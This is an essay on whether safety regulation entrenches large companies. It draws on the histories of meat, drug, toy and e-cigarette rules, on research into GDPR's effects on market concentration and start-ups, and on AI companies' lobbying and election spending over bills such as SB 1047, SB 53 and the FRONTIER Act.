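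The history of SB 1047 fits the weakening account. According to Obsolete, supporters weakened the bill in August 2024 to reduce industry opposition. They dropped a proposed state regulator and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care". They also removed the attorney general's power to seek penalties before a model had caused catastrophic harm or posed an imminent danger. Anthropic had asked for several of these changes. Calvin thought some of its concerns were fair, and said California's budget deficit was another reason to drop the regulator.

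Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October 2026, drew a similar complaint. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and feared it would forestall stronger regulation. The blogger thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that it overrode more state law and had weaker enforcement, but also quoted Charlie Bullock, who was less critical. Bullock thought the draft improved auditors' access to information, and that Anthropic might reasonably not trust the executive branch with emergency powers. Anthropic replied that federal law should override state safety laws only if it set a very strong standard, and it has promised revisions, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

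If industry influence mostly weakens rules, small companies may seem to have little to fear from it. Sometimes small companies push for weaker rules themselves. Two of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed cited Mistral, a French start-up whose co-founder, a former senior official, lobbied for a provision that would exempt the company from parts of the EU's AI Act.

But a rule can become weaker for the largest developers and more burdensome for everyone else. One of the European experts described companies trying to move duties from the developers of general-purpose models to the businesses that deploy them. The developers would then avoid the compliance costs, and some of those costs would fall on the small firms that build products on their models.

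## What happened to food, drug, toy and tobacco companies after safety backlashes

Other industries had safety scandals long before AI did, and in some, enough time has passed to see which firms survived the laws that followed.

### Meat inspection

In February 1906 Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, a novel in which Chicago meatpackers sell diseased animals and poisoned rats as food. Meat sales fell, and by the end of June Congress had passed the Meat Inspection Act. It required federal inspection of meat sold across state lines or abroad and let the Department of Agriculture set sanitary rules for the plants.

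According to Newman's *Playing the Defense* (2024), the largest packers, Armour, Swift and Morris, had wanted some form of inspection for years. (Newman is a fellow of the Mises Institute, which favours free markets, and regards the law as cronyism.) Germany and other European countries had banned American pork, and American meat exports fell from $134 million in 1881 to $69 million in 1882. A government stamp might reopen those markets, and an earlier inspection act, from 1891, provided one at taxpayers' expense.

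But small firms also used food safety against larger rivals. Local butchers were losing customers to cheap beef that Chicago packers shipped in refrigerated railcars. In 1889 they lobbied 20 state legislatures to require inspection of live animals, which would have shut out beef slaughtered in another state. Libecap (1992), in *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection*, attributes the 1891 act partly to the fears of local slaughterhouses and of farmers who sold to the big packers.

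The main fight over the 1906 meat inspection law was about who would pay for inspections. Senator Albert Beveridge's bill would have charged the meatpackers. Thomas Wilson, who represented them before a House committee, said they had no objection to any number of inspectors "provided we do not have to pay for them". He also complained that small firms had an advantage because no inspector condemned their diseased animals. The packers' allies in the House restored public funding, and the Senate gave way. In Newman's account, the big packers didn't start the campaign for the law, but they rewrote the law to suit themselves.

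Public funding spared small packers a fee too. But the department could decline to send an inspector to a plant too small to justify the expense, and the plant then had to stop selling across state lines. Small packers also had to rebuild their plants and buy separate machines for some products, while the Chicago firms' newer plants needed few changes.

Newman reports that the number of interstate meatpackers fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910. But in the first year of that period, the official count of plants under federal inspection rose from 163 to 708, according to *The Need of State and Municipal Meat Inspection to Supplement Federal Inspection* by Farrington, who was assistant chief of the bureau that ran the inspections. Both figures could be right, because one company can own several plants and many small packers may have closed after 1907. Still, a two-thirds fall is hard to reconcile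 with so many newly inspected plants, and I would not rely much on Newman's figures without knowing how the trade counted its members.

The law exempted farmers and retail butchers. It also did not cover meat sold within one state, so a packer could stay in business without inspection by giving up interstate trade. Farrington estimated that butchers slaughtered nearly 5 million cattle without federal inspection in 1907, compared with 7.6 million slaughtered under it.

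The big packers' share of federally inspected slaughter rose from 60% in 1908 to 69% in 1919. The First World War could also explain this rise, since European governments were buying huge amounts of American meat and the big Chicago packers were best placed to supply it. By 1929 their share had fallen to 58%. Refrigerated trucks had moved slaughtering closer to the farms, and grocery stores had begun to buy directly from small packers. The inspection law was still in force, so any advantage it gave the big packers did not entrench them for long.

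The law probably made meat safer. Newman accepts that it improved quality, though he thinks better refrigeration would have reduced the danger anyway. Plants outside the federal system were often filthy. Only 23 of the 327 that Indiana's board of health visited met the state's sanitary standards. At one uninspected slaughterhouse in an eastern city, a butcher said people killed their animals there because federal inspectors would condemn the sick ones. Farrington was arguing for more inspection and had reason to choose bad examples, but the butcher's remark describes a real problem with the exemptions, which kept small firms in business but also let people slaughter sick cattle without inspection.

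### Drugs before thalidomide

In 1937, more than 100 Americans died after a Tennessee company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous solvent. After the scandal, a 1938 law required companies for the first time to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before selling it. The FDA had at most 180 days to refuse approval.

This case is the best counter-example among the older ones, because the industry stayed open to competition afterwards. Grabowski and Vernon report in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (1977) that innovation flourished for two decades. By the end of the 1950s companies were introducing more than 50 new drugs a year, and 51 companies launched at least one between 1957 and 1961.

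That counts against the idea that requiring approval before sale always consolidates an industry. The law may still have harmed small firms, though. Antibiotics and psychiatric drugs were opening large new markets, which would have attracted companies under almost any rules and could have hidden a modest burden.

The 1938 law also had a large safety benefit. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in Europe, never went on general sale in the United States, although some doctors received it for experimental use. The FDA was still reviewing the application, and had not rejected it, when the harm became known (Cato Institute, 2024). The delay protected the public, although such delays are costly to start-ups.

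### Drugs after thalidomide

Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mainly over high prices and exaggerated claims. He also wanted to make companies license their patented drugs to competitors. Thalidomide gave him the public support he had lacked. The 1962 amendments required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe, gave the FDA control over human trials, and removed the 180-day limit. Congress left the licensing requirement out of the final law.

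The new drug rules did not address the thalidomide scandal very well. Two drug researchers quoted by the Cato Institute believed the rules would not have kept the drug off the market.

Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how much of the fall was due to the 1962 drug amendments, Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, modeled how many new drugs companies would want to launch, given the size of the market and the number of drugs already in it. He fitted the model to the years 1948 to 1962 and projected it forward. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year without the amendments, so he attributed the whole decline to them.

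His estimate is based on only 15 years of data. The number of new drugs had also already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, although his model accounts for nearly all of that fall. A comparison with Britain gives his estimate some support. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

Grabowski and Vernon looked at which companies the new drugs came from. They measured each company's innovation by the sales of its new drugs in their first three full years.

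| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | 233 | 93 | 76 |
| Companies launching at least one | 51 | 34 | 23 |
| Share of innovation, four most innovative companies | 46.2% | 54.6% | 61.0% |
| Share of innovation, four largest companies | 24.0% | 25.0% | 48.7% |
| Share of all drug sales, four largest companies | 26.5% | 24.0% | 26.1% |

The last two rows are the most interesting for AI. The largest companies' share of innovation doubled while their share of sales hardly changed, so a measure of concentration based on sales would have missed the shift. Small drug companies displace big ones by introducing new products, so this is closer to evidence of entrenchment than anything in the meat case.

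Part of the fall from 51 companies to 23 would be expected even if the law burdened every company equally, because when there are fewer new drugs, fewer companies introduce one. Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, tested directly for an unequal burden by comparing the research productivity of American drug companies of different sizes, using British trends to remove changes unrelated to the FDA. Smaller American companies suffered "devastating reductions" in productivity. The largest suffered modest reductions and apparently benefited overall, because they gained sales from weakened competitors. Salop and Scheffman's theory of raising rivals' costs predicts this pattern.

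The FDA and others offered a different explanation, that researchers had already made the easy discoveries. If so, companies in every country should have struggled. Grabowski and Vernon found that the research cost of a new drug rose in Britain too, but rose more in the United States. They estimated that regulation alone roughly doubled the American cost. So both explanations seem to be partly right.

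Large companies could also launch a drug abroad and earn money from it while the FDA was still deciding. About two-thirds of the American-discovered drugs that reached Britain in 1972–74 arrived in the United States later or had not arrived. A company without foreign operations could license its drug to someone abroad, but that cost more.

The amendments also had a benefit, because patients stopped paying for many drugs that did not work. The FDA reviewed some 3,400 products it had approved between 1938 and 1962 and judged about three in ten ineffective. Peltzman thought the loss of useful new drugs outweighed this saving, and estimated the net cost to consumers as equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. But his paper does not cover the amendments' effect on drug safety, so it doesn't show whether they were worthwhile overall.

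Some of the damage to competition may be reversible. According to *Peltzman Revisited*, significantly more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell after the United States eased its rules on generic drugs in 2017.

### Toys and lead paint

In 2007 companies recalled a series of toys contaminated with lead, six of them made by Mattel and its subsidiary Fisher-Price. Congress responded with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008. The act set strict limits on lead and some plastic softeners, and it required manufacturers to have products for children aged 12 and under tested by an independent laboratory.

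Testing could cost hundreds or thousands of dollars for each toy model, according to Reason's *Plastic Politics*. At $1,000 a model, a workshop that sells 100 wooden trains pays $10 per train, while a company that sells a million pays a tenth of a cent. A per-model cost is harder on small firms than a single yearly fee would be, because a craftsman with 30 designs has to pay it 30 times.

Mattel, which already owned several laboratories, spent $1 million lobbying for a provision that let companies use their own laboratories for safety tests if these were "firewalled" from the rest of the business and approved by the government. In August 2009 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) granted Mattel's request to use its own laboratories, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Third-party safety tests not required for Mattel*. The commission approved two more the following April and said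 Mattel had shown that they would protect consumers at least as well as an outside laboratory, according to Kerr (2010), *Mattel can use own labs for safety tests*.

Small toymakers were furious that a company behind the recalls had received this treatment. The Handmade Toy Alliance, their trade group, said the law was hurting hundreds of companies with clean records. It also noted that Mattel's shares had risen 33% in six months. But most share prices were recovering from the financial crisis at the time.

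Some firms surely suffered, but we can't tell from the alliance's complaints or Mattel's exemption how many closed. In February 2009 the commission suspended enforcement of most of the testing and certification requirements, according to a CPSC staff document. In 2011 Congress gave lasting relief to small-batch makers, those with no more than $1 million in yearly revenue. If they made no more than 7,500 units of a product, they could skip some outside tests for it, but not the most important ones, such as those for lead paint. This relief came three years after the law passed, too late to help any makers that had already quit.

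The commission counted 172 toy recalls in the 2008 fiscal year and 34 in 2011. *Supplemental Statement of Commissioner Robert S. Adler* (Adler, 2011) defended the rules as a way to catch dangerous toys before they reach the shops, and the drop in recalls fits that view. But recalls also depend on how hard regulators look, and 2008 followed a scandal that had increased scrutiny of toys.

### Tobacco and e-cigarettes

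Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, supported the Tobacco Control Act of 2009, as did the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. Philip Morris's main competitors opposed the bill and nicknamed it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". They feared that limits on advertising would preserve Marlboro's lead by making it harder for smaller brands to win over its smokers.

The 2009 Tobacco Control Act gave the FDA power over tobacco products. Cigarettes already on sale in February 2007 could stay on the market, but new products generally needed the agency's permission. Yet Philip Morris, which had about half the American cigarette market in 2009, had slightly less 15 years later.

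The permission requirement had a far greater effect on e-cigarettes, which barely existed when Congress wrote the law. The FDA extended its rules to them in 2016, and a court later set September 2020 as the deadline for applications. A shop that mixed its own liquids might sell hundreds of combinations of flavour and nicotine strength, and each counted as a separate product. Companies applied for more than 6 million products. Within a year the FDA had rejected over 900,000 flavoured products, mostly from small firms, because the applicants had not shown that the benefit to adult smokers outweighed the risk to the young.

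R.J. Reynolds won the first authorisation for an e-cigarette in October 2021. NJOY, an independent company, won authorisation for some products in 2022, and Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris, bought NJOY the next year. At the end of 2024, every authorised e-cigarette belonged to a big tobacco company.

Factors other than company size also affected the FDA's decisions. The FDA was especially wary of flavours, which small firms relied on. In 2022 it also rejected Juul, then one of the best-selling brands, though it reversed that decision in 2025. Many of the small firms' customers bought unauthorised disposable e-cigarettes, largely from China, instead of switching to the big companies' products, so the legal market was much more concentrated than the market as a whole.

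Vaping among American high-school students fell from 27.5% in 2019 to 7.8% in 2024. The FDA's refusals may have contributed, but Congress also raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21 in late 2019, and an outbreak of lung injuries that year frightened many people. The refusals also harmed health if they kept smokers from switching to flavoured e-cigarettes. The law left the most dangerous products on sale while requiring their newer competitors to seek permission.

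### What the laws had in common

| Law | Approval before sale | Testing or inspection | Relief for small firms | Effect on small firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meat, 1906 | Yes | Public funding, but costly changes to plants | Farmers, retail butchers and in-state sales exempt | Some left interstate trade; number uncertain |
| Drugs, 1938 | Yes, with a 180-day limit | Safety of each drug | None | No visible consolidation |
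| Drugs, 1962 | Yes, with no time limit | Safety and effectiveness of each drug | None | Large loss of innovation |
| Toys, 2008 | No | Outside tests of each model | From 2011 | Hardship, but no measured consolidation |
| E-cigarettes, from 2016 | Yes | Evidence for each product | Little | Almost none won approval |

Five laws can't show how much each feature matters, especially as the features tend to occur together. They are also famous cases, and the average rule has a much smaller effect. *Regulation, entrepreneurship, and firm size* (Chambers, McLaughlin and Richards, 2022) found that across American industries, a 10% increase in the number of regulatory restrictions is associated with a 0.5% fall in the number of firms, whatever their size. It is also associated with a 0.6% fall in employment, but only in small firms.

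The two drug laws are the most useful comparison because they covered the same industry and had the same regulator. Both required approval before sale. The 1962 law changed how much evidence a company needed and how long the FDA could take, so expensive tests and open-ended delay look more harmful to small firms than the approval requirement itself.

California's SB 53 has almost none of the features that accompanied consolidation in other industries, and it does not require anyone to approve a model before its release. The FRONTIER Act's audits would cost developers more than complying with SB 53, though smaller developers would not have to use licensed verifiers. The history of meat inspection gives some support to the fear of a verifier shortage, because free inspection did not help packers that inspectors would not visit.

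A licence for each new frontier model, of the kind OpenAI called for in 2023, would most resemble the 1962 drug law. Its effect would depend heavily on whether it had a deadline and a size threshold. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would be stricter while it lasted, but it would stop the leading developers too.

The toy law is the nearest parallel in the product market. Rules for children's chatbots can apply to every product, and legislators may be reluctant to exempt small companies, because a small company's chatbot can harm a child as badly as a large one's. Software also changes much faster than toys do. If a law required a $50,000 assessment after every major update, a company that updated its chatbot six times a year would pay $300,000 a year. At a 20% profit margin, it would need $1.5 million in revenue to cover that. If the law required only one assessment a year, it would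 need $250,000 in revenue.

Exempting small chatbot makers would avoid the problem, but it could recreate the one the butcher described. Teenagers who dislike the limits on a large company's chatbot could move to an exempt one, as many vapers moved to unauthorised brands. In a compromise suggested by the 2011 toy law, small firms would skip the less important tests but still have to do the ones that guard against the worst harm.

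## What Europe's privacy law did to smaller firms

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, limits what companies may do with personal data, such as names, addresses and identifiers that track people across websites. Companies must keep records of how they use such data, protect it, report breaches, and correct or delete it when people ask. The law applies to firms of any size and covers more than 20 million of them, according to Jiménez Hernández, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. He cites survey estimates that complying costs about $1.7 million for small and medium-sized firms and over $70 million for the largest. For a company with $20 million in revenue, $1.7 million is 8.5% of revenue, while $70 million is 0.14% for a company with $50 billion.

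The GDPR is probably the best-measured digital precedent for AI rules. It became enforceable across the EU on 25 May 2018, so researchers can compare the weeks before and after. Outsiders can also observe much of what it regulates, because anyone can record which companies a website sends data to. American firms with no European customers don't have to obey it, so they can serve as a comparison group, though the comparison is sometimes imperfect because some websites changed how they treated visitors everywhere.

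### Websites kept Google and dropped its rivals

A news website relies on other companies, called vendors, to sell its advertising space, count its visitors and host its videos. Vendors usually receive some personal data, so each one adds to the website's legal risk. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied which vendors websites dropped when the law took effect. They used software to visit more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018, simulating a user in France, and recorded every vendor that each homepage contacted.

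Within a week of the deadline, the average website was using 12.4 vendors, down from 14.5. Johnson and colleagues defined a vendor's market share as its share of all links between websites and vendors. The HHI, a measure of market concentration, rose by 17%, from 146 to 171. These figures are low partly because they combine advertising brokers, video hosts and every other kind of vendor into one market. In advertising alone the HHI rose from 348 to 436, and in audience measurement, which Google Analytics dominates, it rose from 4,116 to 4,355.

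The index rose because the leading vendors lost a smaller percentage of their customers than other vendors did. When a website had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival's, and dropped one, it kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Websites that made a similar choice between Facebook and another social-media vendor kept Facebook 87.2% of the time. Without Google and Facebook, the index would have fallen slightly, from 46 to 43, so the law seems to have favoured those two companies rather than larger vendors in general. Both still lost customers. The share of websites using Facebook, for example, fell from 49.8% to 45.0%, but its rivals lost more.

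In *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose. Most vendors lost market share, and Google was the exception. They observed the websites as an American visitor would, so they could detect the law's effects only where websites also changed what Americans saw. The finding about Google is more credible because two studies with such different vantage points agree on it.

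### Consent or caution?

Economists had expected consent to favour famous companies, since people might let Google track them but refuse a vendor they had never heard of. Johnson and Shriver say the law could also help large firms because those firms have more resources for compliance, and websites may prefer them as vendors for their better products or compliance.

The evidence favours websites' own choices over visitors' consent as the explanation for the rise in concentration. Johnson and colleagues compared websites that used a known tool for consent requests or privacy notices with those that didn't, and concentration, measured by the HHI, rose by 25 points in both groups. Websites also kept using Google and Facebook, even though both were harder to use because in 2018 neither had joined the industry's standard system for passing on visitors' consent.

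But the law barely tested the effect of requiring consent. Most websites that asked for it offered an easy "OK" and put the alternatives behind another click, and many contacted vendors before the visitor had answered. In an August 2018 survey of 1,000 popular European sites, none named its vendors on the first screen, so visitors could hardly reject a small vendor because they didn't recognise its name. Consent could still favour famous companies under a law that gave people a real choice, so this result doesn't refute the theory.

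### Did the concentration last?

By December 2018, the average website had as many vendors as before the law, and overall concentration, measured by the HHI, was back to its starting level. The main exception was advertising, where the HHI was still 6.3% higher, at 367 compared with 345. Because most of the rise in concentration disappeared within six months, it does not amount to entrenchment.

The return to 14.5 vendors may not be a full recovery, though. Vendor use had grown by about 6% in the year before the deadline, and if that growth had continued without the law, the average website would have had about 15 vendors by the end of 2018. Johnson and colleagues lacked a clean comparison group that could settle this, and they trust their one-week results more than their six-month ones.

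By contrast, the use of privacy-compliance tools more than doubled, and the concentration index for that market rose from 3,825 to 5,985. The market was tiny, and the true rise was probably smaller because the calculation left out newcomers. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that a new legal duty would create a competitive market in audits.

### Apps and start-ups that never appeared

A market can become less competitive if new firms stop entering, even when no existing firm gains share. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that GDPR caused about a third of available apps to disappear and that the number of new apps halved in the following quarters.

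A response from the University of Oxford (2022) argued that the study probably overestimated how many apps the law drove out, because it had no control group and lacked a key variable. Apps disappear for many reasons, including developers losing interest and Google removing them for breaking its rules. Without a group of apps that the law didn't affect, it is difficult to tell how many would have disappeared anyway.

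Whether users lost much depends on which apps disappeared. Suppose one new app in 1,000 becomes popular. If nobody can predict which ones will, users lose five of ten popular apps when the number of new apps falls from 10,000 to 5,000. If developers can predict it, those with weak ideas will give up first and users may lose almost nothing. Janßen and colleagues used a model of app demand and entry to estimate that the law would eventually reduce consumer surplus (the value people get from apps beyond what they pay) by about a third. That result depends on disputed estimates of exit and entry. The surviving apps became less intrusive, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*.

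Research on venture capital has a better comparison group. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared investment in European start-ups with investment elsewhere. The published version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, found that the number of deals and the amounts raised fell in Europe relative to the United States and the rest of the world. The effect was strongest for newer ventures and for those that relied on data or sold to consumers. It was much weaker between 2016, when the law passed, and 2018, when it took effect, which suggests that investors were reacting to the start of enforcement.

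The size of the effect is less certain. According to ITIF's *Venture capital invested in EU technology firms has fallen* (2018), the first version found 18% fewer deals and a fall of more than half in the total invested. DCI, which publicised a later version, reported 26.1% fewer monthly deals and 33.8% less money per deal. Those figures imply a fall of about 51% in the total (1 − 0.739 × 0.662), which is similar to the first version's result, but fewer deals account for more of the fall.

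Comparisons with America can also exaggerate Europe's loss. If an investor moves $10 million from a Berlin start-up to one in Boston, the gap between the two regions grows by $20 million, although Europe lost only $10 million. These results also cover less than a year of the law's operation, and investors may have returned once they understood the law better.

### The cost of data for small and large firms

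The most careful estimate of the law's effect on firms comes from *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024). It uses records from a large cloud-computing provider, which rents storage and computing power to other businesses, to compare about 16,300 European firms with about 16,400 similar American ones. All of the firms used data centres only on their own side of the Atlantic. Before the law, the two groups' data storage had followed similar trends. By the law's second year, the European firms were storing about 26% less data and doing 15% less computing than they would have if they had kept pace with the American firms.

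Demirer and colleagues then converted this change in behaviour into a cost. They estimated how firms adjust their mix of data and computing when prices change, and from that calculated that data would have to become 22% more expensive on average to explain the shift in Europe. The figure was 29% for the smallest fifth of firms and 14% for the largest fifth. These estimates cover costs that grow with the amount of data a firm holds, such as security and deletion requests, so small firms were at a disadvantage even before counting fixed compliance costs.

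The effect on a firm's total costs was much smaller, because storing data is a small part of most budgets. For software firms, data became 28% more expensive, which raised the combined cost of data and computing by 5.3%. That combined cost makes up about 12% of a software firm's spending, so production costs rose by about 0.6% (5.3% × 0.118). The increase was 0.16% in services and 0.08% in manufacturing. If software firms of all sizes spend similar shares on data, the gap between the smallest and largest fifths would be roughly 0.3% of production costs. That gap, like the penalty Trebbi and colleagues measured for mid-sized American firms, is unlikely to decide who wins a market.

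The estimate is consistent with the fall in venture investment. It leaves out fixed costs, such as employing a data protection officer, which are hardest on new firms. It also covers only established customers of the cloud provider, so it misses start-ups that never formed. And it excludes multinationals, so it doesn't measure how much the law cost Google or Facebook.

### Weak enforcement against the giants

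A website that broke the rules in 2018 was unlikely to be fined. Regulators issued no fines to the web-tracking industry until December 2020, when France fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. In January 2022, France fined Google another €150 million and Facebook €60 million. In a survey of 30 national regulators, 21 said they lacked the staff, money or technology they needed.

The main studies of website vendors end in 2018, so they can't show what happens when regulators pursue the largest companies. Tougher enforcement could have weakened those companies or strengthened them. Large fines would have cost Google and Facebook money and perhaps forced them to collect less data. But fear of fines seems to have driven websites towards the two companies in the first place. The number of vendors fell sharply at the deadline and recovered as months passed without penalties, while concentration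 persisted in advertising, the category that regulators criticised most. Demirer and colleagues found that firms in countries with stricter regulators cut their data storage by an extra six percentage points, but the difference could be due to chance.

The maximum fine is also proportionally harsher for small firms. It is 4% of worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is greater, so the limit is €20 million for any company with revenue under €500 million. A firm with revenue of €10 million could in theory be fined twice its revenue. In practice, regulators have been far more lenient. A quarter of the 1,730 public fines that Demirer and colleagues collected were under €2,000, while Meta received a fine of €1.2 billion in 2023.

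Websites with only a few European visitors cut about twice as many vendors as those with mostly European audiences. Johnson and colleagues suspect that sites with few European visitors were so cautious because the law bases fines on worldwide revenue. A company with €1 billion in revenue, a tenth of it from Europe, risks a €40 million fine, or 40% of its European revenue.

### Would a size threshold have helped?

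Most GDPR duties apply to firms of every size, whereas laws such as California's SB 53 exempt small AI developers. The extra data costs that Demirer and colleagues measured are therefore poor evidence that frontier safety laws will hurt small developers. They are better evidence about rules for AI products, such as children's chatbots, if those rules don't exempt small firms. The venture study is also relevant to such rules, since new companies selling to consumers were among the hardest hit.

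The vendor studies are a bigger problem for the argument that exemptions protect small firms. Websites dropped small vendors at least partly to reduce their own legal risk, and exempting the vendors would not have removed that risk. The same could happen in AI if a law makes a developer's customers liable. SB 53 places its duties on the developer, so a hospital that buys a model from an exempt company breaks no rule and has little reason to switch. The federal bills on hacking by AI agents are closer to the GDPR, because the business operating an agent could be liable along with its developer. That business might well choose a well-known developer that can promise to cover its losses.

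Lawmakers could reduce this problem by protecting customers who carry out a specified set of checks, whichever developer they choose. The checks would have to be ones that a small developer could pass.

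## Which AI companies have backed and fought AI bills

The economist Bruce Yandle introduced the idea of a bootlegger-and-Baptist coalition in a 1983 article to explain which groups get the rules they want. He thought a rule is most likely to be adopted when one group, the Baptists, can defend it on moral grounds and another, the bootleggers, can profit from it. The bootleggers lobby quietly, while the Baptists let politicians support the rule without appearing to serve a business and help enforce it by watching for violations.

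The two groups need not meet, and neither has to be cynical. An R Street Institute article casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists but accepts that many of them are sincere and that people in the industry may share their concerns.

If the theory describes AI, the companies that gain from a safety rule should support it and care what form it takes. A tax on Sunday alcohol might have reduced Sunday drinking as much as a ban did, but the state would have received the money instead of the bootleggers. A leading AI developer should likewise favour the rules that cost its rivals most, such as licences and detailed technical mandates.

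Commentators have used Yandle's idea to explain policies from clean-air laws to the Kyoto Protocol, but it has had little systematic testing. It is also easy to apply in hindsight to any rule that some company likes. AI allows a somewhat better test because the same few companies have taken positions on a series of bills.

### The record from 2023 to 2026

| Measure | Support | Opposition, or changes sought |
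|---|---|---|
| Federal licensing, 2023 | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive | By 2026 OpenAI opposed letting officials decide on releases |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Elon Musk of xAI; Anthropic, hesitantly, after amendments | Google, Meta and OpenAI |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic; Meta called it a step in the right direction once it had passed | OpenAI lobbied against it, then asked in 2026 for a stronger version |
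| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | OpenAI, by its own later account | Trade groups representing Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft; Jack Clark of Anthropic criticised it |
| Illinois's SB 315, 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI wants a national law to take over from such state laws |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405, 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI would rather have Congress require independent assessments |
| The federal FRONTIER Act, 2026 | OpenAI, for its independent audits | OpenAI has not endorsed the whole bill; Anthropic drafted its own |

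The positions companies took on California's SB 1047 in 2024 are evidence against the theory that the largest AI developers favor regulation because it entrenches them. The three companies with the most to protect opposed the bill, while the two youngest, Anthropic and xAI, supported it. Anthropic was lukewarm and told Governor Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that it was not certain.

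Anthropic was much more supportive of SB 53. In its endorsement, Anthropic (2025) said the bill would formalise what it and many other frontier developers already did. Such a rule can raise rivals' costs, but Anthropic said Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar practices, so the bill would have added little to their costs either. Anthropic also praised the bill for exempting start-ups and for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. A company trying to burden small competitors would want start-ups covered and prescriptive mandates included, although Anthropic gave up nothing by praising an exemption that was already in the bill.

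OpenAI's position changed the most. In 2025 it warned Newsom about the cost of state rules, writing that "large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot". According to Transformer, while the company was lobbying, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to expand the law by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing and to meet stricter cybersecurity standards, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

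The next month OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that the rules should apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier and should not entrench incumbents. He also endorsed SB 813, which would set up a process for designating qualified safety assessors, and AB 1405, which would set standards for AI auditors. He acknowledged that OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse some of the California bills it now supported. But he listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported", without mentioning that the company had lobbied against it.

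OpenAI then backed the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act, the first time it had supported a federal requirement of that kind (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said that both large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and outside audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). This shared support is the closest example in the record to Yandle's coalition.

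Support for licensing would fit the theory even better, because licensing can keep rivals out of the market altogether and so would do the most to protect OpenAI. Altman called for licensing in 2023, but the company had moved away from it by June 2026. According to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026), OpenAI then wanted compulsory federal evaluations of the most capable models before release, without giving regulators any say over whether a developer could deploy them.

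Meta has been more consistent. Mark Zuckerberg told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator would be a mistake, according to UNN's *Zuckerberg opposed the creation of a single AI regulator in the US*, which relays a Politico report. He reportedly feared that it would create bureaucratic barriers and slow American companies. He also argued in a 6,500-word manifesto that foreign models could pull ahead if the government acted to delay American ones.

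Meta's opposition arguably fits the theory, because many in the industry think it has fallen behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as Reporter.gr's *Το μανιφέστο του Μαρκ Ζάκερμπεργκ υπόσχεται να «σώσει» την Αμερική* notes. But Meta is also far more profitable than OpenAI or Anthropic and could pay for audits more easily. And Musk supported SB 1047 in 2024, even though xAI was then a newcomer.

Public positions are an imperfect test because Yandle's bootleggers lobby in private. But leaks suggest that private lobbying has mostly been for weaker rules. Zuckerberg used his call to argue against a regulator. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft reportedly lobbied against the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models without opposing them publicly.

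### Election spending

Two networks of super PACs (political committees that can spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates) fought over AI regulation in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future wants light federal rules. Its main donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Public First wants stricter rules, and its backers include Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Public First says it spent more than $63 million, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

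Much of the money went into one Democratic primary in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost in June. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed the two networks' filings and found a slightly lower total of $21.3 million. That was 42% of the $50.7 million the networks spent on all the primaries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's figures.

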